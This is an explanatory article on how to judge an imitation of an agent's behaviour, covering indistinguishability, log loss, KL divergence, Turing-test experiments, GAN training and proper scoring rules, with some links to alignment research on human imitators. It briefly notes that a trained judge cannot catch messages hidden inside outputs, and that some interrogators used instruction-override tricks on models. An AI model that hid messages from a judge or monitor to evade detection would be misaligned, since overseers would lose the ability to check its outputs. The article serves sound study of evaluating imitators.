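# What counts as a successful imitation of an agent's behaviour: indistinguishability, predictive accuracy and tolerated error

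## What is imitated, and three ways to define success

An imitator is a system meant to produce the outputs that another agent would produce in the same circumstances. That agent may be a person, such as a driver or a translator, or another machine. Imitation is more common in machine learning than the word suggests. Paul Christiano (2016) points out in *How common is imitation?* that object recognition systems copy the people who labelled the images, translation systems copy human translators, and transcription systems copy human transcribers.

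People mostly want an imitator so that they can use it in place of the agent, who may be slow, expensive or unavailable. They can judge how good the imitator is by at least three standards: nobody can tell its outputs from the agent's, it predicts what the agent does with high probability, or it departs from the agent's behaviour at no more than an agreed rate. An imitator can meet one of these standards and fail another.

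### Where the question arose

The oldest of the three definitions comes from Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typewritten messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's part. To succeed, it has to mislead the interrogator only as often as the man did.

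Imitation in machine learning has a different origin and involves no interrogator. Researchers use it because it is often easy to demonstrate a task but hard to write a reward function (a numerical score for good performance) that would teach it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, describe the standard method, behaviour cloning, which records what an expert saw and did, then trains a system to predict the expert's actions from those observations. They list Pomerleau's 1988 work on autonomous driving among the classical applications of imitation learning. In behaviour cloning, success means that the predicted actions match the recorded ones.

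The question became more important between 2015 and 2018, when researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as their operators intend, debated whether a learned copy of a human could safely stand in for the human. Christiano described the simplest version in *Against mimicry*, an essay on the explanatory website Arbital, as a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does that. The approach is attractive because the copycat would never carry out a scheme its user would not, but Christiano judged it seriously flawed.

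*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) lists "robust human imitation" among eight open research problems. Taylor and colleagues thought that writing a fully aligned objective by hand looked impossibly difficult. A cautious system could instead consult a human whenever its training left the right action unclear. Taken to its logical conclusion, the system's whole objective would be to do what a trusted human would have done, given some time to think. The open problem is to find a measurable objective under which a better imitation always earns a better score.

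To make the problem precise, Taylor and colleagues imagined a system that receives a question $x$ in each round and must return an answer $y$ of the sort one particular human would give. It learns from a large set of earlier questions and that human's answers. They considered an adversarial training method, in which a second system tries to tell whether the human or the imitator wrote an answer, and the imitator learns to fool it. If the second system understands grammar but not content, they noted, the imitator will learn to write grammatical answers but not necessarily correct ones. They also doubted that imitation would scale to work such as designing a new type of jet engine, because imitating the engineer faithfully might require a detailed psychological model and so be harder than building a system that does the engineering directly.

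These researchers wanted guarantees that a system would make "zero significant mistakes" after a certain period. In discussing another of the eight problems, they found 95% reliability insufficient because even one error could be highly undesirable. The paper's proposed method trains a system to fool a judge, but the paper leaves open whether a system that succeeds at this would also meet the standard on errors. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* considers the same question-and-answer problem and compares the adversarial method with one that scores the imitator by the probability it gave to the human's actual answer. Yudkowsky and Christiano later disagreed about how exact a copy of a human has to be before anyone can rely on it.

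### Behaviour as a probability distribution

All three definitions can use the same description of behaviour. For each input $x$, the agent produces each possible output $y$ with some probability $P(y \mid x)$. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) similarly defines an expert's policy as a map from states of the environment to distributions over actions. If an agent always responds to an input in the same way, that output has probability 1. The imitator is another such map, $Q(y \mid x)$, and it matches the agent exactly if $Q$ equals $P$ on every input that can occur. Theorists call a case realizable when the imitator can in principle do this. Foster and colleagues formulate this as a requirement that the set of policies the learning procedure chooses from contains the expert's own.

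Suppose an agent answers "yes" to a given input 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. The agent might be a clerk deciding refund requests that all read the same on paper.

The clerk need not be tossing a coin. Suppose he telephones each customer and approves the refund exactly when the customer can name the shop assistant who served them, which happens in seven calls out of ten. Anyone who heard the call could predict his answer with certainty. An imitator that sees only the paper form cannot, and from its position the clerk looks random. In general, if $c$ stands for what the agent knows and the imitator does not, the behaviour that the imitator faces is an average over the possible values of $c$:

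$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, c).$$

For "yes" this gives $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.7$.

Such gaps in information are common. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of a driver who hears car horns while the learner's dataset contains only visual data. Conversely, the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that a robot may record some sensory information more accurately than its human teacher. Yet Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) observe in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* that popular methods assume the learner can see everything the expert used to decide.

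Christiano's solution was to let the imitator predict the human's behaviour from whatever sensor readings it has. This makes the target well defined, but the missing information can still cause errors. If an imitator of the clerk answers "yes" to a random 70% of requests, anyone who sees only the forms can't tell it apart from him. Someone who listened to the calls would find that 42% of its answers contradict them ($0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7$), while none of the clerk's do.

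When an agent produces several outputs in sequence, the distribution to be copied also depends on who produced the earlier outputs, because the agent's own outputs carry clues about what it knows. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, simulated an expert who faces five levers and knows which one is correct for that episode. The learner sees only noisy feedback after each pull, so its first pull has to be a guess, with probability 1/5 for each lever. The expert's early pulls are strong evidence about the correct lever, so a learner that treats its own past pulls as the expert's can become convinced by its own guess. In some settings, such a learner repeated its first choice indefinitely and was right only a fifth of the time, even after 2,000 steps of feedback. Learners that inferred the correct lever from the feedback alone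 matched the expert wherever the feedback was informative.

### The three criteria

Indistinguishability is defined relative to a judge, which is any person or procedure that receives an input and the resulting output and answers "agent" or "imitator". The judge's advantage is how much more often it answers "imitator" for the imitator's outputs than for the agent's. A judge that answers "imitator" for 50% of the imitator's outputs and 30% of the agent's has an advantage of 0.2. The imitator only has to supply outputs, and it succeeds if no judge in some stated class has an advantage above a small number $\varepsilon$. A complete definition must specify which judges are allowed, how many outputs they may examine and how much computation they may use.

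High-probability prediction is a more demanding standard. The imitator must assign a probability to every possible output, and it succeeds to the extent that it gave a high probability to what the agent did. Arbital calls this retrodiction because the imitator is scored after the fact, using the agent's actual answer. When an agent's outputs vary, "high" cannot mean close to 1. For example, an imitator that sees only the refund forms cannot correctly be 95% sure of the clerk's next answer. The sensible benchmark is the probability that the agent's own distribution gives to its outputs.

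A tolerated error rate fixes in advance what counts as a deviation and what share of deviations is acceptable. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, Foster and colleagues write the rate as

$$L = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \Pr\left[\text{imitator's action at step } h \neq \text{expert's action at step } h\right],$$

where $H$ is the horizon, the number of successive outputs, and the situations are those that the expert meets. In the realizable case, behaviour cloning keeps $L$ below roughly $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $n$ is the number of recorded runs and $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies. With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 runs and $\delta = 0.01$, that comes to about 1.2%, up to a constant factor. The guarantee contains two allowances: a 1% chance that the training records were unrepresentative, and an error rate of about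 1.2% even if they were not. The "zero significant mistakes" of Taylor and colleagues belongs to the same family, with the tolerance set to nothing and the count restricted to errors that matter.

Much of the literature on imitation learning aims instead to earn as much reward as the expert. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) argues for this standard and stresses that a learner can match the demonstrator's reward without matching its distribution. If several answers are equally good, a learner may choose among them quite differently from the demonstrator and still do as well. The argument is sound where there is an agreed notion of a good answer. Someone who wants a stand-in for a particular person may have no such notion, and matching the distribution works for every reward function at once. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a related point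 about hidden information. If the situations and actions relevant to the outcome have the same joint distribution under expert and imitator, the two earn the same expected reward even when an adversary chooses the reward function.

### Entropy, total variation distance, log loss and KL divergence

Four quantities measure these criteria. In the examples, the 70/30 agent's imitator answers "yes" and "no" with probability 0.5 each. Logarithms are to base 2, so the unit is the bit; multiplying by 0.693 converts bits to nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

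Entropy measures how unpredictable the agent is to someone who knows its probabilities exactly:

$$H(P) = -\sum_y P(y) \log_2 P(y).$$

The 70/30 agent has an entropy of 0.881 bits. A fair coin has 1 bit, and an agent with only one possible output has none. Entropy depends on the information available to the observer, so it would be zero for someone listening to the clerk's telephone calls.

Total variation distance is the largest advantage that any judge, however powerful, can have on one output:

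$$d_{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)| = \frac{1}{2} \sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|,$$

where $A$ ranges over sets of outputs. A set of outputs is in effect a judge, one that says "imitator" whenever the output falls in the set. *Generalized Pinsker Inequality for Bregman Divergences of Negative Tsallis Entropies* (2026) proves that the two expressions are equal. Both distributions sum to 1, so whatever probability $Q$ has in excess of $P$ on some outputs it must lack on the others. The best judge says "imitator" on exactly the outputs that the imitator produces more often, and collects the whole of that excess, which is half the summed differences. For the coin-tossing imitator the best judge says "imitator" on hearing "no", and the distance is $0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2$.

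Log loss scores predictions. Each time the agent acts, the imitator pays minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that output, and the log loss is the average payment. Its expected value is

$$-\sum_y P(y) \log_2 Q(y).$$

The coin-tossing imitator assigns probability 0.5 to whatever happens, so its log loss is 1 bit every time. If an imitator assigns probability zero to something the agent does, its log loss is infinite.

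KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the part of the log loss that a better imitator could have avoided:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log_2 \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

Splitting the logarithm of the ratio shows that expected log loss equals the agent's entropy plus the KL divergence. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $Q$ equals $P$, so no imitator can have an expected log loss below the agent's entropy. Here the divergence, which is the avoidable part of the loss, is $1 - 0.881 = 0.119$ bits. Its value depends on the order of the two distributions, and would be 0.126 bits if the coin-tosser were the agent and the 70/30 system the imitator.

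All four quantities describe a single input, and we can average them over many inputs. For behaviour that unfolds over time, we can also treat the whole sequence as one output, as *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does when it measures imitation by the KL divergence between complete trajectories.

In practice, the log loss is the easiest of these to obtain, since a record of the agent's outputs and the imitator's stated probabilities is enough to estimate it. The KL divergence also requires the agent's entropy, which nobody knows for a human answering open-ended questions. A log loss of 1 bit could mean a perfect copy of an erratic agent or a poor copy of a predictable one. Arbital therefore lists as a disadvantage of scoring by prediction that it is hard to tell when a model is doing badly in absolute terms.

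## Indistinguishable outputs: which judge, how many samples, how much computation

A judge's results have a fixed scale, unlike a log loss. If an output is equally likely to come from the agent or the imitator, a judge who guesses is right half the time, whatever the agent is like.

Suppose the judge answers "imitator" for every output in some set $A$. It is right about the imitator's outputs with probability $Q(A)$ and about the agent's with probability $1 - P(A)$, so at equal odds

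$$\Pr[\text{right}] = \tfrac{1}{2}Q(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 - P(A)\bigr) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 + Q(A) - P(A)\bigr).$$

The difference $Q(A) - P(A)$ is the judge's advantage, which can't exceed the total variation distance. The best possible judge is therefore right with probability $(1 + d_{TV})/2$. For the 70/30 agent and its coin-tossing imitator, whose distance is 0.2, this probability is 60%.

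The formula assumes that an output is equally likely to come from the agent or the imitator. If only one output in a hundred came from the imitator, a judge who always answered "agent" would be right 99% of the time and have no advantage. Turing addressed the opposite problem, a jury that always answers "machine", in a 1952 BBC discussion quoted in Shieber's *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). He suggested that the jury should judge many times and sometimes face a real man.

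Turing also predicted that by around the year 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a forecast, not his criterion for success. It would be a lenient criterion, since a judge who is right 70% of the time when human and machine are equally likely has an advantage of 0.4.

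### How many outputs the judge examines

Suppose an agent answers "yes" 70% of the time and its imitator does so 69% of the time. The distance between them on one answer is 0.01, so the best judge who sees one answer is right 50.5% of the time. Over 10,000 independent answers, the agent will say "yes" about 7,000 times and the imitator about 6,900 times, each with a standard deviation of about 46. A judge who guesses "agent" when the count is above 6,950, and "imitator" otherwise, will be right about 86% of the time.

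| Answers examined | Best judge is right | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 54% | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.27 |
| 4,000 | 75% | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 86% | 0.72 |
| 23,000 | 95% | 0.90 |

The expected gap between the two counts grows in proportion to the number of answers, while chance variation grows only with the square root of that number. Halving the difference between agent and imitator therefore quadruples the number of answers the judge needs. Nobody could detect the 69/31 imitator from a few dozen refund decisions, but a large retailer's yearly accounts would show the difference.

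The distance on one output does not determine how many outputs a judge needs. A second imitator copies the 70/30 agent perfectly except that it replies "maybe" one time in a hundred, which the agent never does. Its distance from the agent is also 0.01, but a single "maybe" proves that the answers came from the imitator. The best judge is right 95% of the time after about 230 answers, compared with about 23,000 for the 69/31 imitator.

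### How much the judge can compute

Total variation distance allows for judges that no computer could run, and cryptographers needed a definition that ignored them. In the early 1980s Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, who were working on encryption, and Andrew Yao, who was working on the generation of random-looking numbers, developed the notion of computational indistinguishability. It applies to a family of pairs $P_n$ and $Q_n$, where $n$ measures the size of the problem, such as the length of a secret key. The two are computationally indistinguishable if, for every judge $D$ that may toss coins and whose running time is at most a polynomial in $n$, and for every polynomial $p$,

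$$\left|\Pr_{y \sim Q_n}[D(y) = 1] - \Pr_{y \sim P_n}[D(y) = 1]\right| < \frac{1}{p(n)}$$

once $n$ is large enough. Here $D(y) = 1$ means that the judge answers "imitator". Cryptographers call an advantage that shrinks this fast negligible.

Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin a million times. The imitator tosses a coin only 128 times and uses a fixed formula to expand the results into a sequence of a million. It can produce at most $2^{128}$ of the $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible sequences, so the total variation distance between the two output distributions is almost exactly 1. A judge who ran the formula on every possible result of the 128 tosses would almost never be wrong, but at $10^{18}$ results a second, this would take about ten trillion years. If the formula is a good pseudorandom generator, no feasible judge does noticeably better than guessing. Nobody has proved that such generators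 exist, although most of modern cryptography relies on the assumption that they do.

If the judge can sample from both the agent and the imitator, requiring its advantage to be negligible on one output also makes it negligible on any polynomial number of outputs. When the agent's outputs in a sequence of $k$ are replaced with the imitator's one at a time, the judge's advantage on the whole sequence is the sum of the changes at each step, so at least one step accounts for at least $1/k$ of it. A judge given a single output can achieve the advantage from that step by generating the other $k-1$ outputs itself. The advantage on $k$ outputs is therefore at most $k$ times the best advantage on one, which is still negligible when $k$ is polynomial. The 69/31 imitator does not meet this definition, because its gap of 0.01 never shrinks.

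Since the definition describes what happens as $n$ grows, it gives no guarantee about a system of one fixed size. A practical version limits both the judge's running time and its advantage, for instance by requiring that no judge running for fewer than $t$ steps has an advantage above $\varepsilon$. Nobody knows how to prove such a statement for imitations of people, so researchers can only try particular judges and report how well each one did.

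### What the judge sees and may ask

Suppose an agent alternates between "yes" and "no", starting with either at random, and an imitator tosses a coin for each answer. A judge who sees only one answer has no advantage, because both systems say "yes" half the time. A judge who sees two successive answers can identify the imitator whenever it repeats itself, which happens half the time, so the advantage rises to 0.5.

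A judge who can choose the questions may do better still by asking about whatever the imitator handles worst. The Turing test is demanding in this respect because the interrogator can ask about anything. But the judge is usually a person without special training who has one short conversation and little time to analyse it, which makes the test weak in other respects.

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, had participants talk for five minutes with either a person or a machine, then say which it was. Judges took OpenAI's language model GPT-4 for a human in 54% of conversations, compared with 22% for ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, and 67% for real people. Jones and Bergen counted GPT-4's score as a pass. However, judges answered "machine" for 46% of GPT-4's conversations and 33% of the human ones, an advantage of 0.13. On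 those figures, people could distinguish GPT-4 from a human, though not well.

### When a machine passes too often

Jones and Bergen (2026) returned to Turing's three-party arrangement in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a human and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one they believed was human. The analysis covered 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

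The researchers instructed some of the models to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with this prompt as the human, over the real person, in 73% of games, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56%. Without the character, the figures fell to 36% and 38%. They picked ELIZA in 23%, which shows that they were not just guessing.

Anyone who knows that a machine wins 73% of its games can identify it 73% of the time by reversing the interrogator's verdict. In the terms used above, the reversed verdict has an advantage of 0.46 at telling which of the two witnesses is the machine. Because each game compares two conversations, the total variation distance for a single conversation could be as low as half that, 0.23, if the two conversations are independent. GPT-4.5 therefore passed as human without being indistinguishable from humans.

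Reversing the verdicts requires some knowledge of the machine, because against ELIZA a reversed verdict would be right only 23% of the time. The interrogators received no feedback during the experiment, so they could not learn that their verdicts about GPT-4.5 were usually wrong.

Jones and Bergen recognised that a score significantly above 50% might count as failing a test of indistinguishability. They replied that people also differ in how human they seem, so one real person could regularly beat others at the game. Human witnesses might also have done so if they had been told to play an introverted nineteen-year-old. GPT-4.5's behaviour may therefore fall within the normal human range, which is a good reason not to call it inhuman. But the agent being imitated in this experiment was whichever participant was in the other seat, so a person who won 73% of games would also be distinguishable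 from a randomly chosen participant.

A score near 50% does not prove indistinguishability either, because opposite errors can cancel out. LLaMa's 56% combines 45% among the undergraduates with 65% among the Prolific participants. Accepting the undergraduates' verdicts and reversing those from Prolific would have given the right answer in 149 of 247 games, or 60%. The undergraduates' 45% was within the range of chance, so the split is only suggestive. They may have had an advantage because they shared local knowledge with the human witnesses, such as where to eat on campus.

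Jones and Bergen also ran a longer version, in which 205 Prolific participants talked for 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, which won 59% of its games. LLaMa won 56% and ELIZA 17%. Even with three times as long to talk, ordinary interrogators could not reliably spot GPT-5 or LLaMa. The choice of questions may matter more than the time. In the five-minute games, most interrogators made small talk, but the most accurate ones typed nonsense or tried standard tricks for overriding a model's instructions. Few interrogators did either, and the researchers could not tell whether these methods worked or whether better judges happened to use them.

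Other recent studies change the judge or the setting. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed a Turing test in Finnish, which has much less training text than English, and argues that the outcome of a Turing test depends on more than the model. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models talked in groups, each acting as both judge and respondent, and the people still sometimes mistook models for humans. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) gives language models 557 pairs of dialogues from the three-party experiment and asks them to pick out the human. These judges see the same words as the original interrogators but cannot ask their own questions. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) compares people with GPT-4 and GPT-5 as judges of the same human and machine answers.

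### People and trained classifiers as judges

In the largest comparison of this kind, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues collected 36,499 responses from 636 people and 37 AI models, then ran 72,191 Turing-like tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. The language tasks were captioning an image, giving the first word that a cue brings to mind, and holding a conversation. The vision tasks were naming an image's dominant colour, listing three things in it, and looking at it while equipment recorded the person's eye movements. In most of the tests, a judge saw one finished response and decided whether a human or a machine had produced it.

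Human judges did little better than chance. They identified 67% of human captions and 46% of machine captions, an advantage of 0.13. Their advantage was also 0.13 for conversations and only 0.05 for word associations, and they were similarly weak on the vision tasks. For eye movements, the judges' low score is weak evidence of a good imitation, because people are not used to reading such records and may miss even a poor one. When the researchers overlaid the same eye movements on different images as a check, human judges did no better than 50%.

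The researchers also trained simple classifiers, programs that learn to separate two kinds of example, on numerical representations of the responses. The caption classifier identified 72% of the human captions and 83% of the machine ones without seeing the images. Its advantage was 0.55, about four times that of the human judges on the same material. For word associations, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Can You Spot the Bot?* reports that the AI judge recognised 91% of machine answers, while people recognised 47%. In the conversation task, the classifier had an advantage of 0.32 although it saw only single sentences.

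Some of this gap comes from practice, since the classifiers learned from thousands of labelled examples and the human judges mostly had none. When the researchers gave both the same small number of examples, people did better on captions, the classifier did better on word associations, and the two were about equal on conversations. When the classifiers had to recognise machines that were missing from their training data, they still beat people on captions and word associations but did slightly worse on conversations.

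The ranking of the imitators also depended on the judge. The chatbot Blenderbot was the hardest imitator for people to detect and the easiest for the classifier. People labelled its conversations with other machines as human 67% of the time, compared with 64% for conversations between two real people.

Zhang and colleagues then let judges question a person and a machine live, through a mobile app. When the machine was OpenAI's GPT-3.5, judges were right every time. Several changes could explain this. The judges now chose the topics and could compare two respondents, and the model sometimes said it was an AI when asked a personal or unsafe question. Response times and message lengths may also have provided clues. In a follow-up with 28 judges and a Llama model whose safeguards the researchers had disabled, the judges made some mistakes, though their accuracy rose as the conversations grew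 longer. GPT-3.5 is now an old model, and Jones and Bergen's results show that newer ones can pass as human under live questioning. Still, the experiment shows that a near-chance score on fixed transcripts can be weak evidence of how the same kind of system will perform under questioning.

### Block's lookup table and Shieber's reply

The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that a machine could pass any such test and still have no intelligence. His machine stores a sensible reply to everything an interrogator could say at any point in a conversation of up to an hour. The replies are those that his fictional Aunt Bertha would have given, and the machine only looks them up. In Shieber's retelling, the machine is only a conduit for Aunt Bertha's intelligence, much like a teleprinter.

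Block was arguing against the claim that passing the test is enough for intelligence. Judged only as an imitation of Aunt Bertha, his machine is flawless for an hour. It would have no replies after that, but no test of an hour or less would reveal this.

Shieber accepted that such a machine is logically possible and asked whether it could exist physically. His reply uses an interactive proof, in which a verifier with limited computing power questions a more powerful prover. Suppose the prover claims that two large networks have different structures, which the verifier cannot check directly. She secretly picks one network at random, shuffles the labels on its points, shows the prover the result and asks which network she picked. If the structures differ, he can always work out the answer. If they are the same, the shuffled copy contains no clue and he has to guess. The chance of guessing correctly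 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so 20 correct answers make the verifier almost certain that the structures differ.

Shieber applied similar reasoning to conversation. The judge picks $k$ lines of questioning at random from all the possible ones. If the machine could respond sensibly to no more than half of all possible lines, the probability that it would respond sensibly to at least 75% of those picked is below $e^{-k/16}$. This bound is about 1 in 500 for $k = 100$ and 1 in $10^{27}$ for $k = 1{,}000$.

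The second step concerns the memory a machine needs to store its replies. If the questions are fixed in advance, it needs only one reply for each, but if it must be ready for half of all possible questions, the storage it needs grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Shieber estimated, generously, that the observable universe could hold at most $10^{200}$ bits. English carries about one bit of information per letter, so a table that size would run out after about 670 characters of conversation, or less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe could store $10^{1200}$ bits, an 800-word conversation would be enough to exhaust them.

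The argument rules out a pure lookup table. As Shieber acknowledged, it does not show that every machine that passes is intelligent. One might be compact enough to exist and still produce its replies in a way that Block would consider unintelligent.

The argument's useful point for judging imitations is that the questions must be unpredictable, because anyone can prepare a system for a known list. Shieber pointed out that a transcript is therefore much weaker evidence than taking part in the conversation, because a reader cannot know whether the questioner stuck to topics that the system handled well. He also noted Block's example of a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other. An imitator that secretly forwarded every question to the real agent would pass in the same way, but it could not replace the agent when the agent was unavailable.

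### Training an imitator against a judge

Developers can also use a judge to train the imitator, as in the adversarial method that Taylor and colleagues considered. The standard form is the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. In a GAN the judge is a neural network that assigns each output a probability $D(y)$ of having come from the agent, or in the original application from a set of real images. Training adjusts the judge to raise the following quantity and the imitator to lower it:

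$$\min_Q \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}[\log D(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}[\log(1 - D(y))].$$

For a given imitator, the ideal judge is

$$D(y) = \frac{P(y)}{P(y) + Q(y)}.$$

When the imitator of the 70/30 agent tosses a coin, the ideal judge assigns a probability of $0.7/1.2 = 0.58$ that a "yes" came from the agent, and $0.3/0.8 = 0.375$ that a "no" did. The imitator scores better if it says "yes" more often. Once it says "yes" 70% of the time, the judge assigns every answer a probability of one half and can do no better than guessing.

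With an ideal judge, this training minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of the KL divergences from the agent and from the imitator to the midpoint between them. It is zero only when the imitator matches the agent exactly, and for the coin-tosser it is 0.030 bits. A real judge is a network of limited size that learns alongside the imitator, so it may fail to tell the two apart even when the divergence is above zero.

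Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon adapted the method in 2016 to agents that act over many steps, such as drivers, and called it generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). The judge receives pairs, each made up of a situation and the action taken in it. The imitator acts in the environment and earns a reward when its pairs look like the agent's. Behaviour cloning trains an imitator only on situations that the agent encountered, whereas GAIL also tests it in situations that result from its own mistakes. This requires a simulator or some other place where the imitator can make those mistakes safely. Like anyone who sees the alternating agent's answers one at a time, the judge misses patterns that span several steps, unless the description of each situation includes what happened before it.

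The main strength of adversarial training is that checking an output is often easier than producing it. Arbital gives the example of imitating people who always solve the Sudoku puzzles they are given. An imitator that cannot do this will return grids with mistakes. A judge that cannot solve Sudoku either can still find the mistakes by checking that the grid keeps the original clues and that every row, column and box contains each digit once. If the imitator never succeeds, the judge's advantage is 1, and the developer knows that the imitation has failed completely.

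The judge can detect the failure without helping the imitator correct it. If every grid is wrong and the judge rejects them all equally firmly, the imitator gets no indication of which attempts came closest. Arbital notes that whenever there is an efficient way to imitate the human, using it earns the imitator a good score. Training may not find that way, however. The judge also cannot penalise differences it cannot detect, such as messages hidden inside images.

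If a judge is right only half the time at the end of training, the imitator may therefore be very good, or the judge may be too weak to detect the remaining differences. Training a new, larger judge on the finished imitator's outputs is one way to find out. This is worth trying because, in the caption experiment, a simple classifier that never looked at the images found differences that most people had missed.

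## Predicting the output: the most likely answer versus the right probabilities

A developer who distrusts judges can compare the imitator's predictions with what the agent did. Predictive accuracy can then mean two things. If the imitator names a single output for each input, its accuracy is its agreement rate, the share of cases in which the agent gives that output. If it states probabilities, they are scored by log loss. A perfect copy is best on both measures when the agent always responds to an input in the same way, but when the agent's responses vary, an imitator with the best possible agreement rate is a poor copy.

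### The 70/30 agent

Modal prediction means always giving the agent's single most likely output, which for the 70/30 agent is "yes". It agrees with the agent 70% of the time. If an imitator says "yes" with probability $q$, without knowing anything more about the case, its agreement rate is

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.$$

The rate of agreement rises until $q = 1$, so an imitator agrees with the clerk most often by answering "yes" every time. An imitator that copies the clerk's frequencies, with $q = 0.7$, agrees only 58% of the time. The clerk would give the same answer to two refund requests that read the same on paper equally often.

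Log loss reverses the ranking. Modal prediction gives "no" a probability of zero, so its log loss becomes infinite the first time the agent says "no". The imitator that samples 70/30 has the minimum expected log loss, which equals the agent's entropy of 0.61 nats (0.88 bits).

A judge can also easily catch the modal predictor. Suppose the judge sees ten answers and says "imitator" if all of them are "yes". It will always identify the modal predictor, and will mistake the agent for an imitator with probability $0.7^{10} \approx 0.03$, so its advantage is $1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97$. No judge has any advantage against the imitator that samples 70/30.

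| Imitator | Agreement rate | Log loss (nats) | Best judge's advantage, one answer | Best judge's advantage, ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 70% | infinite | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| "Yes" 70% of the time | 58% | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 50% | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.48 |

Which imitator is better depends on what it is used for. A customer who wants to know whether to expect a refund should use the modal predictor. But if a retailer replaced the clerk with the modal predictor, the retailer would approve all of the next 10,000 requests, whereas the clerk would have refused about 3,000.

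An imitator's stated probabilities can also differ from its behaviour. A system might correctly assign "yes" a probability of 70% and then say "yes" every time. Its stated probabilities have the minimum log loss, but its outputs are as easy to detect as those of any system that always predicts the most likely answer. A low log loss is therefore informative about a system's outputs only if the system samples from the probabilities it states.

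### Why log loss rewards the right probabilities

The theory behind log loss comes from weather forecasting. A scoring rule penalises a forecaster according to the stated probabilities and what then happens. The rule is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating what they believe, and strictly proper if every other statement does worse. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the problem to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. John McCarthy was the first to state the property clearly, in 1956.

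Log loss is strictly proper. If an imitator of the 70/30 agent gives "yes" a probability of $q$, its expected loss is

$$-0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln(1-q).$$

The slope of this expression, $-0.7/q + 0.3/(1-q)$, is zero only at $q = 0.7$. If the imitator moved from 0.7 to 0.8, its loss would fall by 0.13 nats whenever the agent said "yes" and rise by 0.41 nats whenever the agent said "no". On average, this exaggeration would increase its loss by 0.03 nats.

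The agreement rate does not encourage an imitator to give the right probabilities. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) discusses the linear score, which is the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If an imitator samples from its stated distribution, its expected linear score equals its agreement rate. The linear score is improper, because someone who believes "yes" has a 70% chance gets a higher expected score by claiming 100%.

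Gneiting and Raftery also cover the zero-one score, which is 1 if the outcome that the forecaster called most likely occurs and 0 otherwise. The rule is proper, because reporting the true probabilities maximises the expected score, but not strictly proper, because other reports can score equally well. If an agent says "yes" 70% of the time, imitators that give "yes" a probability of 0.51, 0.7 or 0.99 all get the same expected score, but their expected log losses are 0.69, 0.61 and 1.39 nats.

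A drawback of log loss is that it becomes infinite when a forecaster gives zero probability to an outcome that then occurs. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with day-ahead forecasts of solar flares from 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts were on the wrong side of 50% in 27.3% of cases, and Trinity College Dublin's in 27.5%. Yet Trinity's log loss was 0.587, while the Korean agency's was infinite. The economist Reinhard Selten objected in 1998 that log loss treats this mistake as "an unforgivable sin", a value judgement he thought unacceptable.

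The Brier score avoids infinite penalties. For yes/no outcomes, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. It is also strictly proper, so the honest imitator scores best, with 0.21 against 0.25 for the coin-tosser and 0.30 for the modal predictor (lower is better). However, the Brier score ranked the Korean forecasts above Trinity's. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so choosing a rule means deciding which errors matter most. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities. This applies to someone whose stand-in must not rule out rare but important actions. If the agent's rare outputs are only typing errors, though, Selten's complaint is fair.

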